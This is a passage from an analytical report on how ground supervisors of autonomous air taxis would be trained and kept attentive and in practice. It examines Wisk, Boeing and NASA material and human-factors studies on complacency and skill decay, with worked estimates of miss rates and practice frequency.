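According to their job advertisements, Reliable Robotics expects its lead test pilot to coordinate the training of contract pilots, and Joby Aviation expects its senior remote pilot to keep developing the standard operating procedures as the project changes. So anyone who writes a training course for Joby now would have to revise it often.

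### How NASA trains remote operators

NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia gives a much fuller account of its training program in *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program* (Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues). In 2023, the center prepared operators to take full responsibility for a small drone flying out of sight. Until then, a safety pilot in the field had watched the drone and could take over from the remote operator.

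The researchers observed and interviewed operators, divided the job into goals and smaller tasks, and built the training around those tasks. An airline could use the same method for air taxi supervisors once it had decided what their duties would be.

Only five people met the entry requirements. Each already held two NASA qualifications, one for operating a ground station on site and another for doing so remotely under a safety pilot. They also needed field experience, training in teamwork and battery management, and a third-class medical certificate, the standard for private pilots. The listed requirements include no cockpit hours.

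The program had four blocks:

1. **Introduction:** Trainees reviewed the software, flight planning and crew communication. In a 40-minute check at the end, they had to prepare and fly a complete simulated flight, and the instructor repeated the material for anyone who was not yet proficient.
2. **Normal flights:** For two and a half hours, an instructor covered the test area's obstacles, landing sites and link coverage, and how the automation behaves in each phase of flight.
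3. **Emergencies:** Trainees faced nine simulated emergencies in random order.
4. **Live flights:** Trainees controlled a real drone manually from the workstation, practiced avoiding traffic and handled an encounter with another drone.

Many of the emergencies tested judgment as much as knowledge of a checklist. In one, GPS failed and the drone began to descend automatically while the wind pushed it toward the edge of its permitted area. The trainee had to decide whether to let it land or cut the motors and let it fall. In another, a small airplane appeared on the airspace display but not on the trainee's main screen, and the trainee had to order the drone down to 200 feet.

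Other exercises dealt directly with trust in the automation. When the drone maneuvered to avoid traffic, the trainee had to judge whether the maneuver was sufficient or intervention was needed. In the most complicated exercise, both command links failed and then another aircraft came close. The trainee could no longer command the drone and had to follow it on a separate display and keep the crew informed.

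Instructors judged each trainee's decisions, confidence, communication and adherence to procedures, without a numerical pass mark. Trainees who handled an exercise badly discussed it with the instructor and tried again, and none had to repeat an exercise more than once. All five trainees passed, and each then commanded three or four live flights.

The instructors also required trainees to explain every step and the reason for it. Trainees who had flown the drones often and recently tended to rush, and sometimes skipped steps because they thought they already knew the material. Their explanations showed that they had misunderstood some of the systems. The same could happen to an airline pilot who becomes a supervisor, because much of the job would look familiar.

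Trainees absorbed less after about four hours, and some forgot earlier material when two or three weeks passed between training blocks.

Revesz and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the instructors' subjective judgment. They recommend comparing trained operators with a control group and making the course longer, with more emergencies. Each trainee supervised one eight-rotor drone that flew no higher than 380 feet and carried nobody, while other staff watched the radar and the surrounding airspace. An air taxi supervisor would oversee more aircraft and have to protect passengers, possibly with no earlier experience, so a few days of training would almost certainly be too short.

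### What a supervisor course would need to cover

Most of the subjects for a training course follow from the duties that Boeing and Wisk assign to the supervisor. The table's last column is a rough judgment of which recruits would already know part of each subject.

| Subject | What the supervisor would use it for | Who has a head start |
|---|---|---|
| Flight planning | Accepting or rejecting a mission intent | Pilots |
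| Instrument rules and radio | Obtaining clearances and following instructions | Pilots and controllers |
| Aircraft and battery | Checking systems and judging a diversion | Pilots, in part |
| Automation | Predicting what the software will do next | Drone pilots, in part |
| Workstation | Sending commands and reading alerts | Few recruits |
| Several aircraft at once | Deciding which one needs attention first | Controllers |
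| Lost link and other failures | Telling controllers what the aircraft will do | Drone pilots |
| Handovers | Giving a colleague a complete picture of a flight | Controllers |
| Teamwork | Working with fleet, vertiport and hospitality staff | Airline pilots |
| Cybersecurity | Responding to signs of unauthorized interference | Few recruits |

No single background covers the whole list, which may be why Wisk found it hard to choose between a pilot and a controller. Wisk could accept both and train them differently, giving pilots more practice at handling several aircraft and controllers more practice at flight planning. People from outside aviation would need all of this training.

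The supervisor's commands should take little time to learn. In a poster of the steps in a simulated flight, Wisk (2024) shows the supervisor receiving a spoken departure release from air traffic control and then clicking "liftoff" and "execute". Trainees would need much longer to learn when not to click, for example when the forecast wind at the destination has changed since the fleet manager wrote the plan.

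Supervisors' emergency training would differ from pilots'. Lovegren, Wisk's head of autonomy, told Aviation Week that the company does not expect the supervisor to step in during an emergency and thinks doing so would add risk. A course based on this view would spend less time on intervening quickly and more on recognizing when to leave the aircraft alone. Recognizing this might have prevented the Global Hawk crash in North Dakota.

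Supervisors would still have to practice intervening and know when overriding an automatic procedure is likely to help. NASA's exercise in judging an automatic avoidance maneuver is a good model, although Wisk's supervisor might have no authority over that maneuver.

The number of trainees would also affect the design of the course. An operator that staffed ten supervisor positions for 16 hours a day, seven days a week, would have 1,120 hours to fill each week. That would take 28 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for vacations or illness. NASA trained five people with two instructors and needed a simulation engineer on site to run the exercises. Revesz and colleagues recommend a simulator that instructors can operate themselves, and an airline would have even more reason to want one because it would have more people to train.

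A final practical test should include several aircraft needing attention at once, since this is what makes the job different from NASA's. For example, a trainee might be supervising three simulated air taxis when one loses battery power and begins to divert. A controller then orders a turn for the second, while the third is two minutes from landing. The trainee would have to check the diversion, carry out the turn and hand over at least one aircraft. The examiner could time each step and note anything the trainee left out.

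Someone who passed this test with three aircraft would be qualified to supervise only three. Wisk eventually hopes to assign each supervisor five, eight, or ten or more aircraft, according to Aviation Week, and the operator would have to retest its supervisors for each larger number.

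## How the plans deal with complacency

Wisk and Boeing have published a lot about overloaded supervisors but very little about supervisors who stop paying attention. Boeing's concept does not contain the words "complacency", "vigilance", "boredom" or "fatigue". It uses "trust" only in connection with public acceptance and cybersecurity, not with how far a supervisor should rely on the software.

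None of the five words appears in Wisk's post about creating the supervisor's role, its 2025 post about workload, or its poster about its simulation laboratory, *From Autonomy Lab to Fleet Operations*. Wisk may still cover the subject in unpublished work.

Boeing concedes that people are poor at monitoring and proposes automatic alerts to compensate. Wisk's Lovegren told Aviation Week that people are "not great at going from relaxed states" to intense activity. He does not want a supervisor to become "a fighter pilot during an emergency". Boeing and Lovegren would both give the difficult task to software, but neither explains how the supervisor would stay attentive to the tasks that remain.

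Boeing's plan also allows a supervisor to oversee several aircraft only if the "human workload and cognitive bandwidth" required are low. But having little to do encourages complacency, and supervisors will have less reason to look closely at Wisk's aircraft as the aircraft improve.

It is unclear how much supervisors would have to do. Lovegren expects them to "not be doing much at all" on normal flights. Yet a supervisor who always had three aircraft on 30-minute flights would start 48 flights in an eight-hour shift. Accepting each plan, authorizing each takeoff and ordering each landing would mean 144 routine decisions, nearly all of them "yes". That supervisor would have regular work, but could easily start making these decisions out of habit.

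### What Wisk's tests measure

Wisk described its human factors program in July 2025. The team first uses software to model the sequence of the supervisor's tasks and predict the workload, so it can fix problems before anyone uses a workstation. It then runs simulator trials of both normal flights and flights with problems. The team turns the results into design requirements, such as which alerts should come first and which routine tasks to automate.

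The program's stated aim is to manage workload, which Wisk calls "paramount to safety and efficiency". That is sensible, but managing workload is different from keeping a supervisor attentive. Overload shows up as late or missed tasks, whereas a complacent supervisor may complete every task on time until something goes wrong. Automating more of the routine work could even make complacency worse while improving workload scores.

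Wisk's measures would differ in how much they could reveal about a quiet shift:

| What Wisk records | What it could reveal in a quiet shift |
|---|---|
| Task completion and errors | Little, because there are few difficult tasks to get wrong |
| Reaction time | Slowness, but only when something calls for a reaction |
| Task Load Index questionnaire | Perhaps frustration, though low mental demand would look like a good result |
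| Heart rate variability | Possibly a change in alertness, but not what the person is checking |
| Eye movements | Where the person looks and how often, but not whether they take it in |

Eye tracking is the most promising of these. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026), Ficarella, Maille and colleagues asked 12 people to supervise a simplified autopilot display for about 90 minutes. The autopilot changed the altitude, speed, heading or flaps every 8 to 92 seconds, and the participants judged whether each change followed a rule.

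After longer quiet spells, participants moved their eyes less, held their gaze longer in one place and reacted more slowly. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, which suggests falling alertness. The researchers could therefore distinguish disengagement during a quiet spell from the gradual effect of time on the task.

The differences were small, however. The results imply that lengthening the interval from 8 to 92 seconds slowed reactions by only about a quarter of a second and had no clear effect on accuracy, which averaged 90%. The team also built a statistical model that used eye movements to predict whether the next reaction would be fast or slow. It was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so an alarm based on it would be wrong almost as often as it was right.

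Wisk could not adopt a proven attention monitor from air traffic control either. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a systematic review, found no study that had built a model to predict lapses and validated it on data from live operations. Most of the research took place in simulators.

Wisk could learn a lot with its existing instruments by running long, uneventful sessions and then introducing a problem. Its 2025 post does not report how long the sessions Wisk ran were or whether any were uneventful.

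### Why busy simulations cannot settle the question

A simulation full of failures is a good way to test whether people can handle them, but it doesn't reliably test whether they would notice a rare one, because participants expect trouble and each new problem renews their attention. Wisk's July 2026 simulation with NASA, for instance, included diversions and simultaneous emergencies within four days.

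Commercial service should be very different. Suppose one flight in 10,000 has a problem that only the supervisor can catch. A supervisor watching 48 flights a shift would meet such a problem about once every 208 shifts, close to a working year. By then they would have watched thousands of flights on which careful checking made no difference.

A classic experiment shows how steady automation can affect people who monitor it. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three tasks on a computer flight simulation. They kept a target centered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected most faults. The researchers warned them that the software was imperfect and asked them to catch whatever it missed. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, so only the gauge showed the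 problem, and participants had ten seconds to respond.

In one group the software's reliability stayed constant. For half of these people it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5%), and for the other half it caught nine (56.25%). In the other group its reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Each person completed four 30-minute sessions.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the variable group caught significantly more of the faults the software missed in every later block. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

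Among people whose software had constant reliability, those whose software missed seven faults per block did not perform significantly differently from those whose software missed two. Whether reliability stayed constant seems to have mattered more than how high it was. This is a problem for air taxis, because certification is meant to produce aircraft that behave consistently. An operator cannot make its aircraft less dependable to keep supervisors alert, but it could vary their work in other ways.

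Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported that people became complacent when they had other work to do besides monitoring. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the software's reliability was constant or variable. A supervisor with three aircraft would often have other work, such as reviewing the next flight plan or talking to a controller about a different aircraft. That work would usually be less absorbing than the joystick steering in the experiment, so the effect might be weaker.

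The experiment also differed from air taxi service in how often the software failed. Even the more reliable version missed a fault every five minutes on average. The researchers suspected that complacency would remain a problem at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but did not test this.

More recent evidence comes from remote supervision of automated road vehicles. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to watch video from three, five, seven and nine vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. They had to decide which vehicles were stuck and assign those to another operator. For each vehicle, the screen showed a reason for stopping, a timer and a colored border that normally turned amber after the vehicle had been still for ten seconds.

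Participants helped 92% of the time when a vehicle asked for help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. When the researchers then withheld the amber warning in some cases, participants intervened more often, both when a vehicle needed help and when it did not. The researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles in trouble.

The participants seem to have noticed that an expected message was missing and become suspicious, which counts against the simple idea that people stop thinking once software does most of the work. They had obvious clues, though, because the vehicle had stopped and its timer was running. An air taxi with a faulty sensor might continue smoothly along its route, with nothing on the screen to arouse suspicion. The trials were also short and busy, and with three vehicles, a situation meant to prompt an intervention came up about every three minutes.

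Inattention and reliance on automation do not always increase together. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) reports that participants in a simulation of surveillance with several drones relied less on the automation for one task as time passed. It still concludes that declining vigilance may be a practical problem on such missions. A supervisor could therefore distrust the software and still be too tired or bored to check it well.

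### What alerts would catch and miss

Boeing's alerts would work well for anything software can measure and compare with a plan, such as a late arrival at a waypoint or a battery draining too fast. Software can make these comparisons all day without the lapses in attention that affect people. The wording of an alert also matters. *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, describes a driving experiment in which people took over from the automation faster after an emergency-style warning than after a calmer one.

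An alert cannot help if the alerting software uses the same wrong data as the aircraft. Suppose a faulty sensor shows an air taxi's battery charge as 40% when it is 25%. The aircraft calculates that it can reach its destination and continues. Boeing wants both the aircraft and the supervisor's workstation to monitor the battery, but if both use the same sensor, neither will raise an alert. This is equivalent to the green "OK" light in the 1992 experiment.

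An attentive supervisor might notice that this aircraft seems to have used much less energy than the previous one on the same route. But nothing would prompt them to compare the two, and after several months of accurate readings they might have stopped making such comparisons.

Engineers can reduce this risk with independent measurements. Boeing requires more than one source of position data, which should expose many navigation errors, but it does not describe an equivalent check on battery readings in flight. Even with more sensors, some failures will trigger no alert because nobody thought to write one for them.

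### What required approvals would catch and miss

The approvals required before takeoff would show when a supervisor had left the desk or fallen asleep, because the aircraft would stay on the ground, but not when a supervisor was awake and approving everything.

Railways have long experience with this problem. Many trains have a pedal or button that the driver must operate regularly to prove that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) describes early research that found drivers could learn to respond automatically, and kept operating the device correctly even after their vigilance and awareness of the situation had declined. A supervisor who makes 144 routine approvals a shift could develop the same habit.

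An approval that requires some knowledge of the flight would be harder to give out of habit. For example, the workstation could ask the supervisor to enter the alternate landing site instead of clicking "accept". At 20 seconds per flight, this would take 16 minutes of a shift with 48 flights. Supervisors might still learn to copy the answer from the screen without thinking, so Wisk would have to test the idea.

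Approvals also do not protect the cruise, because a normal flight requires no commands during that phase. A supervisor could become ill just after authorizing a takeoff, and the software might not detect this until the landing was due. Boeing's list of contingencies includes a lost link but not a supervisor who fails to respond while the link is working. The aircraft could presumably treat both in the same way, but the concept does not provide for this.

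### What limits on aircraft numbers would catch and miss

Limiting each supervisor to three aircraft, or fewer at busy times, protects them from having too much to do. Researchers disagree on the right limit. Estimates for automated vehicles and robots range from two to 12, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, the main paper on Bogg and Birrell's experiment.

A supervisor of even a few aircraft has to rely on automation. Brinkmann wrote that operators in NASA's study at the Langley Research Center reported that they could not monitor several vehicles at once. They would need to leave the routine parts of a flight to the software and focus on problems. While a supervisor of three air taxis deals with one of them, he or she depends on the software to report anything unusual about the other two.

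Assigning each supervisor one aircraft instead of three would solve that problem but give the supervisor less to do. On 30-minute flights, takeoffs and landings would come every 15 minutes on average instead of every five, and drone operators in earlier research did worse when they had too little to do. Boeing sets a maximum number of aircraft per supervisor but no minimum level of activity.

Other safeguards would address inattention more directly. The 2026 dissertation also reviewed 52 studies and found 18 ways to maintain vigilance. The most sustainable in real workplaces included sleep and breaks, mindfulness exercises and switching tasks. Boeing mentions shift changes but doesn't say how long shifts should last or how often supervisors should rest.

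Alan Hobbs, the human factors researcher, suggested to Marchbank that designers might plan the supervisors' room to counter sleepiness, moving away from comfortable chairs and subdued lighting. An operator could do this and schedule regular breaks without changing the aircraft. More breaks would require more supervisors, however, and reduce the savings from having each supervisor oversee three aircraft.

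### Whether the aircraft needs an attentive supervisor

Wisk's strongest reply is that its aircraft will be safe even if the supervisor is not paying attention. Lovegren said the company designed it to be "not dependent on the response time of the operator". If the propulsion or flight systems fail critically, the aircraft starts an automatic landing without human input. To support this choice, he pointed out that pilot error contributes to a large majority of the accidents that US investigators track.

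This is a good argument for failures that leave only seconds to act. It is better to have software start the landing than to hope that a bored person will react in time. The argument is weaker for the duties that Boeing and Wisk still assign to the supervisor:

| Duty | What prompts the supervisor | What could happen if they miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Check the flight plan for hazards | A routine approval | The aircraft departs toward a hazard that the software has not recognized |
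| Follow a controller's instruction to turn | A voice call | The aircraft stays on its route, and detect and avoid may have to prevent a collision |
| Judge an automatic diversion | A notification | The aircraft lands at a site that the supervisor knew was unsuitable |
| Report a lost link | An alert | Controllers see the 7400 code but may not know the aircraft's plan |
| Check the systems before landing | A routine approval | A fault goes unnoticed until touchdown |
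| Verify that the aircraft is disarmed | A routine check with the ground crew | People approach an aircraft that is not yet safe |

Another person or system provides some protection in most of these cases, which supports Lovegren's view. A voice call or an alert is also hard to ignore completely. The plan review and the final system check are the duties most exposed to complacency, because the supervisor does them on every flight and almost always finds nothing wrong.

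A simple calculation shows when attention would matter. Let *f* be the chance that a flight has a dangerous problem that the software misses, and *m* the chance that the supervisor misses it too. In *N* flights, the expected number of problems that get past both is:

undetected problems = *N* × *f* × *m*

If an operator makes a million flights a year and the software misses a dangerous problem once in 100,000 flights, supervisors would have ten such problems to catch each year. If they missed 1% of them, one would go undetected every ten years. At 10% it would be one a year, and at 50% it would be five.

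If Wisk could show that the aircraft is at least as safe as a piloted one even when the supervisor misses everything (*m* = 100%), complacency would not be a serious safety problem. Lovegren's comments suggest that this is the aim. But if the safety case depends on supervisors catching some of the software's mistakes, Wisk needs to know how many they would catch. Boeing's long list of duties suggests that it expects supervisors to contribute to safety. The companies have not published estimates of *f* or *m*.

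### A trial that could measure it

Wisk already has much of the equipment for a convincing trial. Its laboratory in Mountain View combines live air traffic data, simulated aircraft and human operators. The simulations run the mission management software that Wisk plans to put on its aircraft.

In the trial, supervisors would work full shifts with normal breaks for several weeks, each overseeing three simulated aircraft. Almost everything would go well. On one shift, at a random time, an aircraft would develop a fault that triggered no alert, such as a battery reading that is too high. The supervisors would have agreed to a study that might include surprises, but they would not know what the fault was or when to expect it.

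Researchers would record whether each supervisor noticed the fault in time for the aircraft to land safely, how long this took and where they had been looking beforehand. The fault would have to produce a visible sign, or the trial would test the display rather than the supervisor. A second group could face the same fault while supervising one aircraft instead of three, to show how much the number of aircraft matters. A third group, of pilots in a cockpit simulator, would provide the comparison with piloted flight that Boeing's safety condition requires.

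Each supervisor could provide only one clean result, because someone who has been caught out will be more watchful afterward. Thirty sessions would therefore need 30 supervisors, each working several weeks of ordinary shifts.

Even a perfect score in 30 sessions would leave a lot of uncertainty. If supervisors miss a fraction *p* of such faults, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* sessions is:

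(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a true miss rate of 10%, the chance of 30 sessions without a miss is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This is unlikely but quite possible. By the usual 95% standard, the highest miss rate still consistent with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For larger trials the limit falls as follows:

| Sessions with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
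| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 30 sessions would raise the limit to about 15%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 supervisors, far more than Wisk could recruit for a trial. The results would also apply only to faults about as noticeable as the one in the trial.

A trial with 30 supervisors would still be worth running because it would probably expose a serious problem. If supervisors missed 20% of such faults, the chance of a perfect score would be only about one in 800. But a perfect score would not be enough for the operator with ten hidden problems a year, because it would not rule out a miss rate of 9.5%. At that rate, about one problem would go unnoticed each year, so the operator would need better software or a much larger trial.

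## How the plans deal with fading skills

A supervisor who notices a problem must still know how to respond, perhaps after years without facing a similar one. Regulators usually handle this risk by requiring recent practice. In the United States, a pilot who has been inactive for six months may no longer fly under instrument rules, as Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) note in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Wisk, Reliable Robotics, Xwing and Joby do not appear to have published an equivalent rule for their ground supervisors.

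### What the companies have published

Boeing's concept includes training for most of the people around the supervisor. Controllers would learn how air taxis perform, ground crews and maintenance workers would earn certifications, and hospitality staff would train in customer service. The concept includes no recurrent training, emergency drills, proficiency checks or minimum recent experience for supervisors. Wisk's 2023 post about the role, its 2025 post about workload and its July 2026 announcement of the NASA simulation don't include any of these either.

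Mark Shikerman, Wisk's manager of human factors engineering, offers the closest thing to a plan. He told Brinkmann in April 2026 that he expects supervisors to train mainly in simulators, but the article does not report how often they would return for more practice.

In 2021, Reliable Robotics wrote that experienced pilots could move into remote jobs by using existing training programs and "knowledge and skills they already have". AIN's *Reliable Robotics Steps Up Remote Piloting Plan with New Partner Daedalean* (2021) also describes highly trained pilots changing roles. Rose, the chief executive, later told Buonocore in *Historic Aviation Milestone Reached Near Silicon Valley* that remote pilots would need FAA certificates for the foreseeable future and training as extensive as a commercial pilot's. He added that the operators who license the system would hire the pilots. The interview does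 not cover practice after the initial training.

Weitering's detailed account of Xwing's control center does not cover fading skills. Brinkmann describes how Joby trains pilots who will fly on board, but not how its remote pilots keep their skills.

Existing rules may fill part of this gap. Boeing assumes that air taxi operators will hold the same kinds of certificate as charter or scheduled airlines, whose pilots must take recurrent training and regular checks. The FAA could apply these requirements to supervisors. But an ordinary instrument check requires the pilot to fly approaches, which a supervisor cannot do, so the FAA would have to decide what to test instead.

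Other remote operators already work under published rules, which vary widely. According to Revesz and colleagues, NASA's Langley center has a 90-day currency requirement for operators who command its small drones remotely, meaning they must have practiced recently to stay qualified. The FAA requires commercial small-drone pilots to complete only online training every 24 months. The National Academies' *Implementation of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems Operational Capabilities* (2025) notes that this process includes no practical training.

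### The case for removing the stick

The companies' designs imply that supervisors will have fewer skills to forget, though none of the companies argues this explicitly. A supervisor who has no control stick doesn't need to stay in practice at landing by hand. Wisk gives frequent and urgent tasks to the aircraft and leaves the human "the more complex, low-frequency tasks". In 2021 AOPA similarly described the future job as needing all of a pilot's decision-making but none of the physical skills.

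This argument is reasonable up to a point. A rusty pilot can make a crisis worse by taking the controls, but a supervisor can't do this because they have no controls. The software also does much of the mental work, such as tracking the aircraft's position and calculating whether the battery will last.

Wisk says the tasks left to supervisors seldom arise, and skills fade when people seldom use them. AOPA gives the example of the Airbus that Captain Chesley Sullenberger ditched in the Hudson River in 2009 after it struck birds. With this kind of automation, software would have done nearly all of the flying, but Sullenberger would still have made, or at least approved, the decision to land on the river instead of trying for a runway.

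Rose told AOPA that Reliable Robotics would present ambiguous choices to the remote pilot. The software would therefore settle the clear cases, so the pilot would get little practice on easy decisions before having to make a hard one.

The best evidence from airline pilots suggests that other skills fade faster than manual flying, so taking away the stick probably would not solve most of the problem.

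### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for about five hours each. The pilots had an average of 17,844 flight hours, 623 of them in the past year. A copilot working with the researchers carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

The pilots first followed a programmed route with different amounts of help. In the hardest version, they had neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Only two of the 16 ever practiced flying this way to maintain their skills. The pilots then navigated by radio beacons without the flight management computer, something none of them practiced. The researchers counted errors large enough to matter in real operations, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

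| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Hold the course by hand on arrival | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Hold the altitude by hand on arrival | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Hold the speed by hand on arrival | 7 of 48 assignments |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Find the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the correct heading afterward | 6 of 16 pilots |

With the autopilot on, the same pilots missed one altitude and four speeds on arrival, so they were only slightly less accurate when flying by hand. They did worse when abandoning an approach, which is a demanding phase. Flying it by hand with the flight director on, they strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases.

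Only one pilot completed the navigation test without an error. The pilots mostly remembered how to tune and follow a beacon. Their more serious mistakes came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots, for example, read an altitude aloud from the chart and then did not descend to it.

The researchers also switched off the automatic failure warnings without telling the pilots, and introduced three instrument faults. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter and 12 strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times. The pilots noticed the fault, so they were not complacent in the ordinary sense, but their ability to work out its cause and respond had weakened.

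Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practiced puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training, but they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so the test alone cannot prove that their skills had declined. A 1971 experiment supports the view that they had. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees could still control the aircraft well but had forgotten many of the procedures.

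Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about, roughly every two minutes. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. Perhaps following along with the automation preserves the skill, although weaker pilots may simply be more inclined to daydream.

The 747 pilots' results are relevant to ground supervisors because the pilots worked regularly and still performed poorly at tasks that software normally did for them. The sample was small, however, and a ground supervisor will not have to navigate by radio beacon.

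### The judgment that remains

Four of the supervisor's duties depend on judgment, and normal flights would give uneven practice at them:

| Duty | What the supervisor must judge | Practice on normal flights |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Whether the software has chosen the best landing site | Almost none |
| Weather | Whether the forecast makes the plan unsafe | Some, when reviewing plans |
| Controller communication | What an unexpected instruction requires | Routine clearances, few surprises |
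| Taking over a colleague's aircraft | What the aircraft is doing and what it needs next | Calm handovers at shift changes |

Diversion is the skill most at risk of fading. The software picks the site, and the supervisor decides only whether to overrule it. To decide well, they must compare sites, remaining energy and conditions on the ground, as they would if choosing the site themselves. On a normal flight, they would have no reason to do this.

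Talking to controllers seems less likely to fade than other skills because the supervisor would request a clearance for every flight. But Boeing wants software to handle many of the routine calls after takeoff, so the supervisor would mainly handle unexpected instructions. A supervisor who speaks fluently on the radio every day could therefore still be slow to enter an urgent turn ordered by a controller.

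Supervisors would learn from shift changes how to hand over a flight calmly, but not how to take one over in the rush of an emergency. In a storm, they might also have to judge a new route, answer a controller and accept another aircraft within a few minutes, having practiced each task only separately.

### How often real practice would come

A simple calculation shows how much practice real flights might provide. Suppose a supervisor oversees *n* aircraft for *h* active hours a shift and works *s* shifts a year. If a flight needs the supervisor's judgment once in every *T* aircraft-hours, then:

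interventions per year = *n* × *h* × *s* / *T*

With three aircraft, six active hours and 200 shifts, the supervisor oversees 3 × 6 × 200 = 3,600 aircraft-hours a year. The companies have not published a value for *T*, so the table tries three:

| One intervention every | One aircraft | Three aircraft | Ten aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 aircraft-hours | 1.2 a year | 3.6 a year | 12 a year |
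| 10,000 aircraft-hours | One in 8 years | One in 3 years | 1.2 a year |
| 100,000 aircraft-hours | One in 83 years | One in 28 years | One in 8 years |

Even with 3.6 interventions a year, a supervisor would have about a 41% chance of going 90 days without one if they came at random. If the four duties in the earlier table came up equally often, the supervisor would practice each less than once a year on average.

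At one intervention in 100,000 hours, most supervisors would never get practice from real events. Each would have about a 70% chance of going ten years without an intervention. A center with 28 supervisors would still see about one a year, so it could turn each event into an exercise for everyone else.

A pilot who oversees one aircraft instead of three gets a third of the practice. Rose said in 2023 that Reliable Robotics' remote pilots would supervise one aircraft at a time. He suggested letting each pilot switch between flights in different time zones, which would add active hours. On the company's 2023 flight with nobody on board, the remote pilot only had to make the radio calls, according to Air Freight News' *Remotely flown cargo plane gets first big test from Reliable Robotics*. Nearly all of her practice came from the simulations beforehand.

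With a higher ratio of aircraft to supervisors, each supervisor gets more practice but has less time for each aircraft. Someone with ten aircraft would get more than three times as much practice as someone with three, but could give each aircraft an average of only six minutes of attention an hour, instead of 20. Adding aircraft for the sake of practice would make little sense, because a simulator can provide it without putting passengers at risk.

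Fading skills are also not a reason to hold back improvements to the software. Suppose aircraft need an intervention once every 1,000 flight hours and well-practiced supervisors get 5% of them wrong. A million flight hours would then bring 1,000 interventions and 50 failures. If better software cut the interventions to ten, there could be at most ten failures, even if the supervisors had forgotten everything. The operator would still want to prevent those ten, any of which could involve an aircraft carrying passengers.

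### What practice could maintain, and at what cost

Simulator sessions are the most promising remedy, and they should be easier to provide for supervisors than for pilots. An airline simulator has to imitate the view from the cockpit and often the aircraft's motion, while Wisk's supervisors would train on the same kind of screens they would use at work. "Nothing is changing from the simulation to the actual flight supervision," Shikerman told Brinkmann. The supervisor's state of mind does change, however, because someone in a simulator knows that no passengers are on board.

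Four sessions of four hours would take up 1% of a supervisor's year, assuming 200 eight-hour shifts. Instructors and workstations would cost extra. With eight problems in each session, a supervisor would practice 32 a year. That is about nine times as many as they would face on real flights if they intervened once every 1,000 hours, and almost 900 times as many if they intervened once every 100,000. The problems could cover all four kinds of judgment. They would have to change between sessions, or supervisors might learn only a few familiar failures, as the 747 pilots apparently had.

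An operator could also insert drills into ordinary shifts. A supervisor might watch two real air taxis and a simulated third, which would then develop a fault. Unlike a scheduled session, this would give the supervisor practice in going suddenly from a quiet hour to an urgent decision. One half-hour drill a month would use six of the supervisor's 3,600 aircraft-hours a year, or less than 0.2%.

The bigger drawback would be that a supervisor absorbed in a simulated emergency might neglect the two real aircraft, so someone would have to be ready to cancel the drill at once. A colleague would have to play the air traffic controller, because taking part would distract real controllers from their own traffic. Such drills would be safest during cargo or test flights, at least until the operator knew how people reacted to them.

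Rotating supervisors through other jobs would help maintain some of their skills. A supervisor who spent every fifth shift as a fleet manager would plan routes around weather and arrange diversions far more often than at the supervisor's desk. Rotation would do less to maintain the skill of replying quickly to controllers. It would also reduce supervision from 3,600 to 2,880 aircraft-hours a year, and each person would need a second qualification because Boeing's fleet manager formally acts as a flight dispatcher.

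Supervisors who kept flying would stay used to weather, air traffic controllers and decisions with real consequences, and would maintain manual skills that the ground job does not use. Flying only for practice would be expensive, but a company with its own cargo airline can combine practice with paid work, as Reliable Robotics does in its line pilot job. This works only while there are piloted aircraft to fly, and it would exclude people who cannot get a pilot's medical certificate, whom Wisk hopes to recruit.

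The simplest remedy may be a small change to the daily work. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots monitor automation more actively, although they doubt how much people can improve at this when the system rarely fails. A workstation could occasionally ask the supervisor to choose a landing site before showing the software's choice. This would take a few seconds and give the supervisor practice at the comparison that a diversion requires. A supervisor of three aircraft could do this only when none of them needed attention.

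Simulator sessions should therefore come first, because they cover all four duties at a known, modest cost. The other remedies would be useful additions but could not replace these sessions.

### Where experienced supervisors would come from

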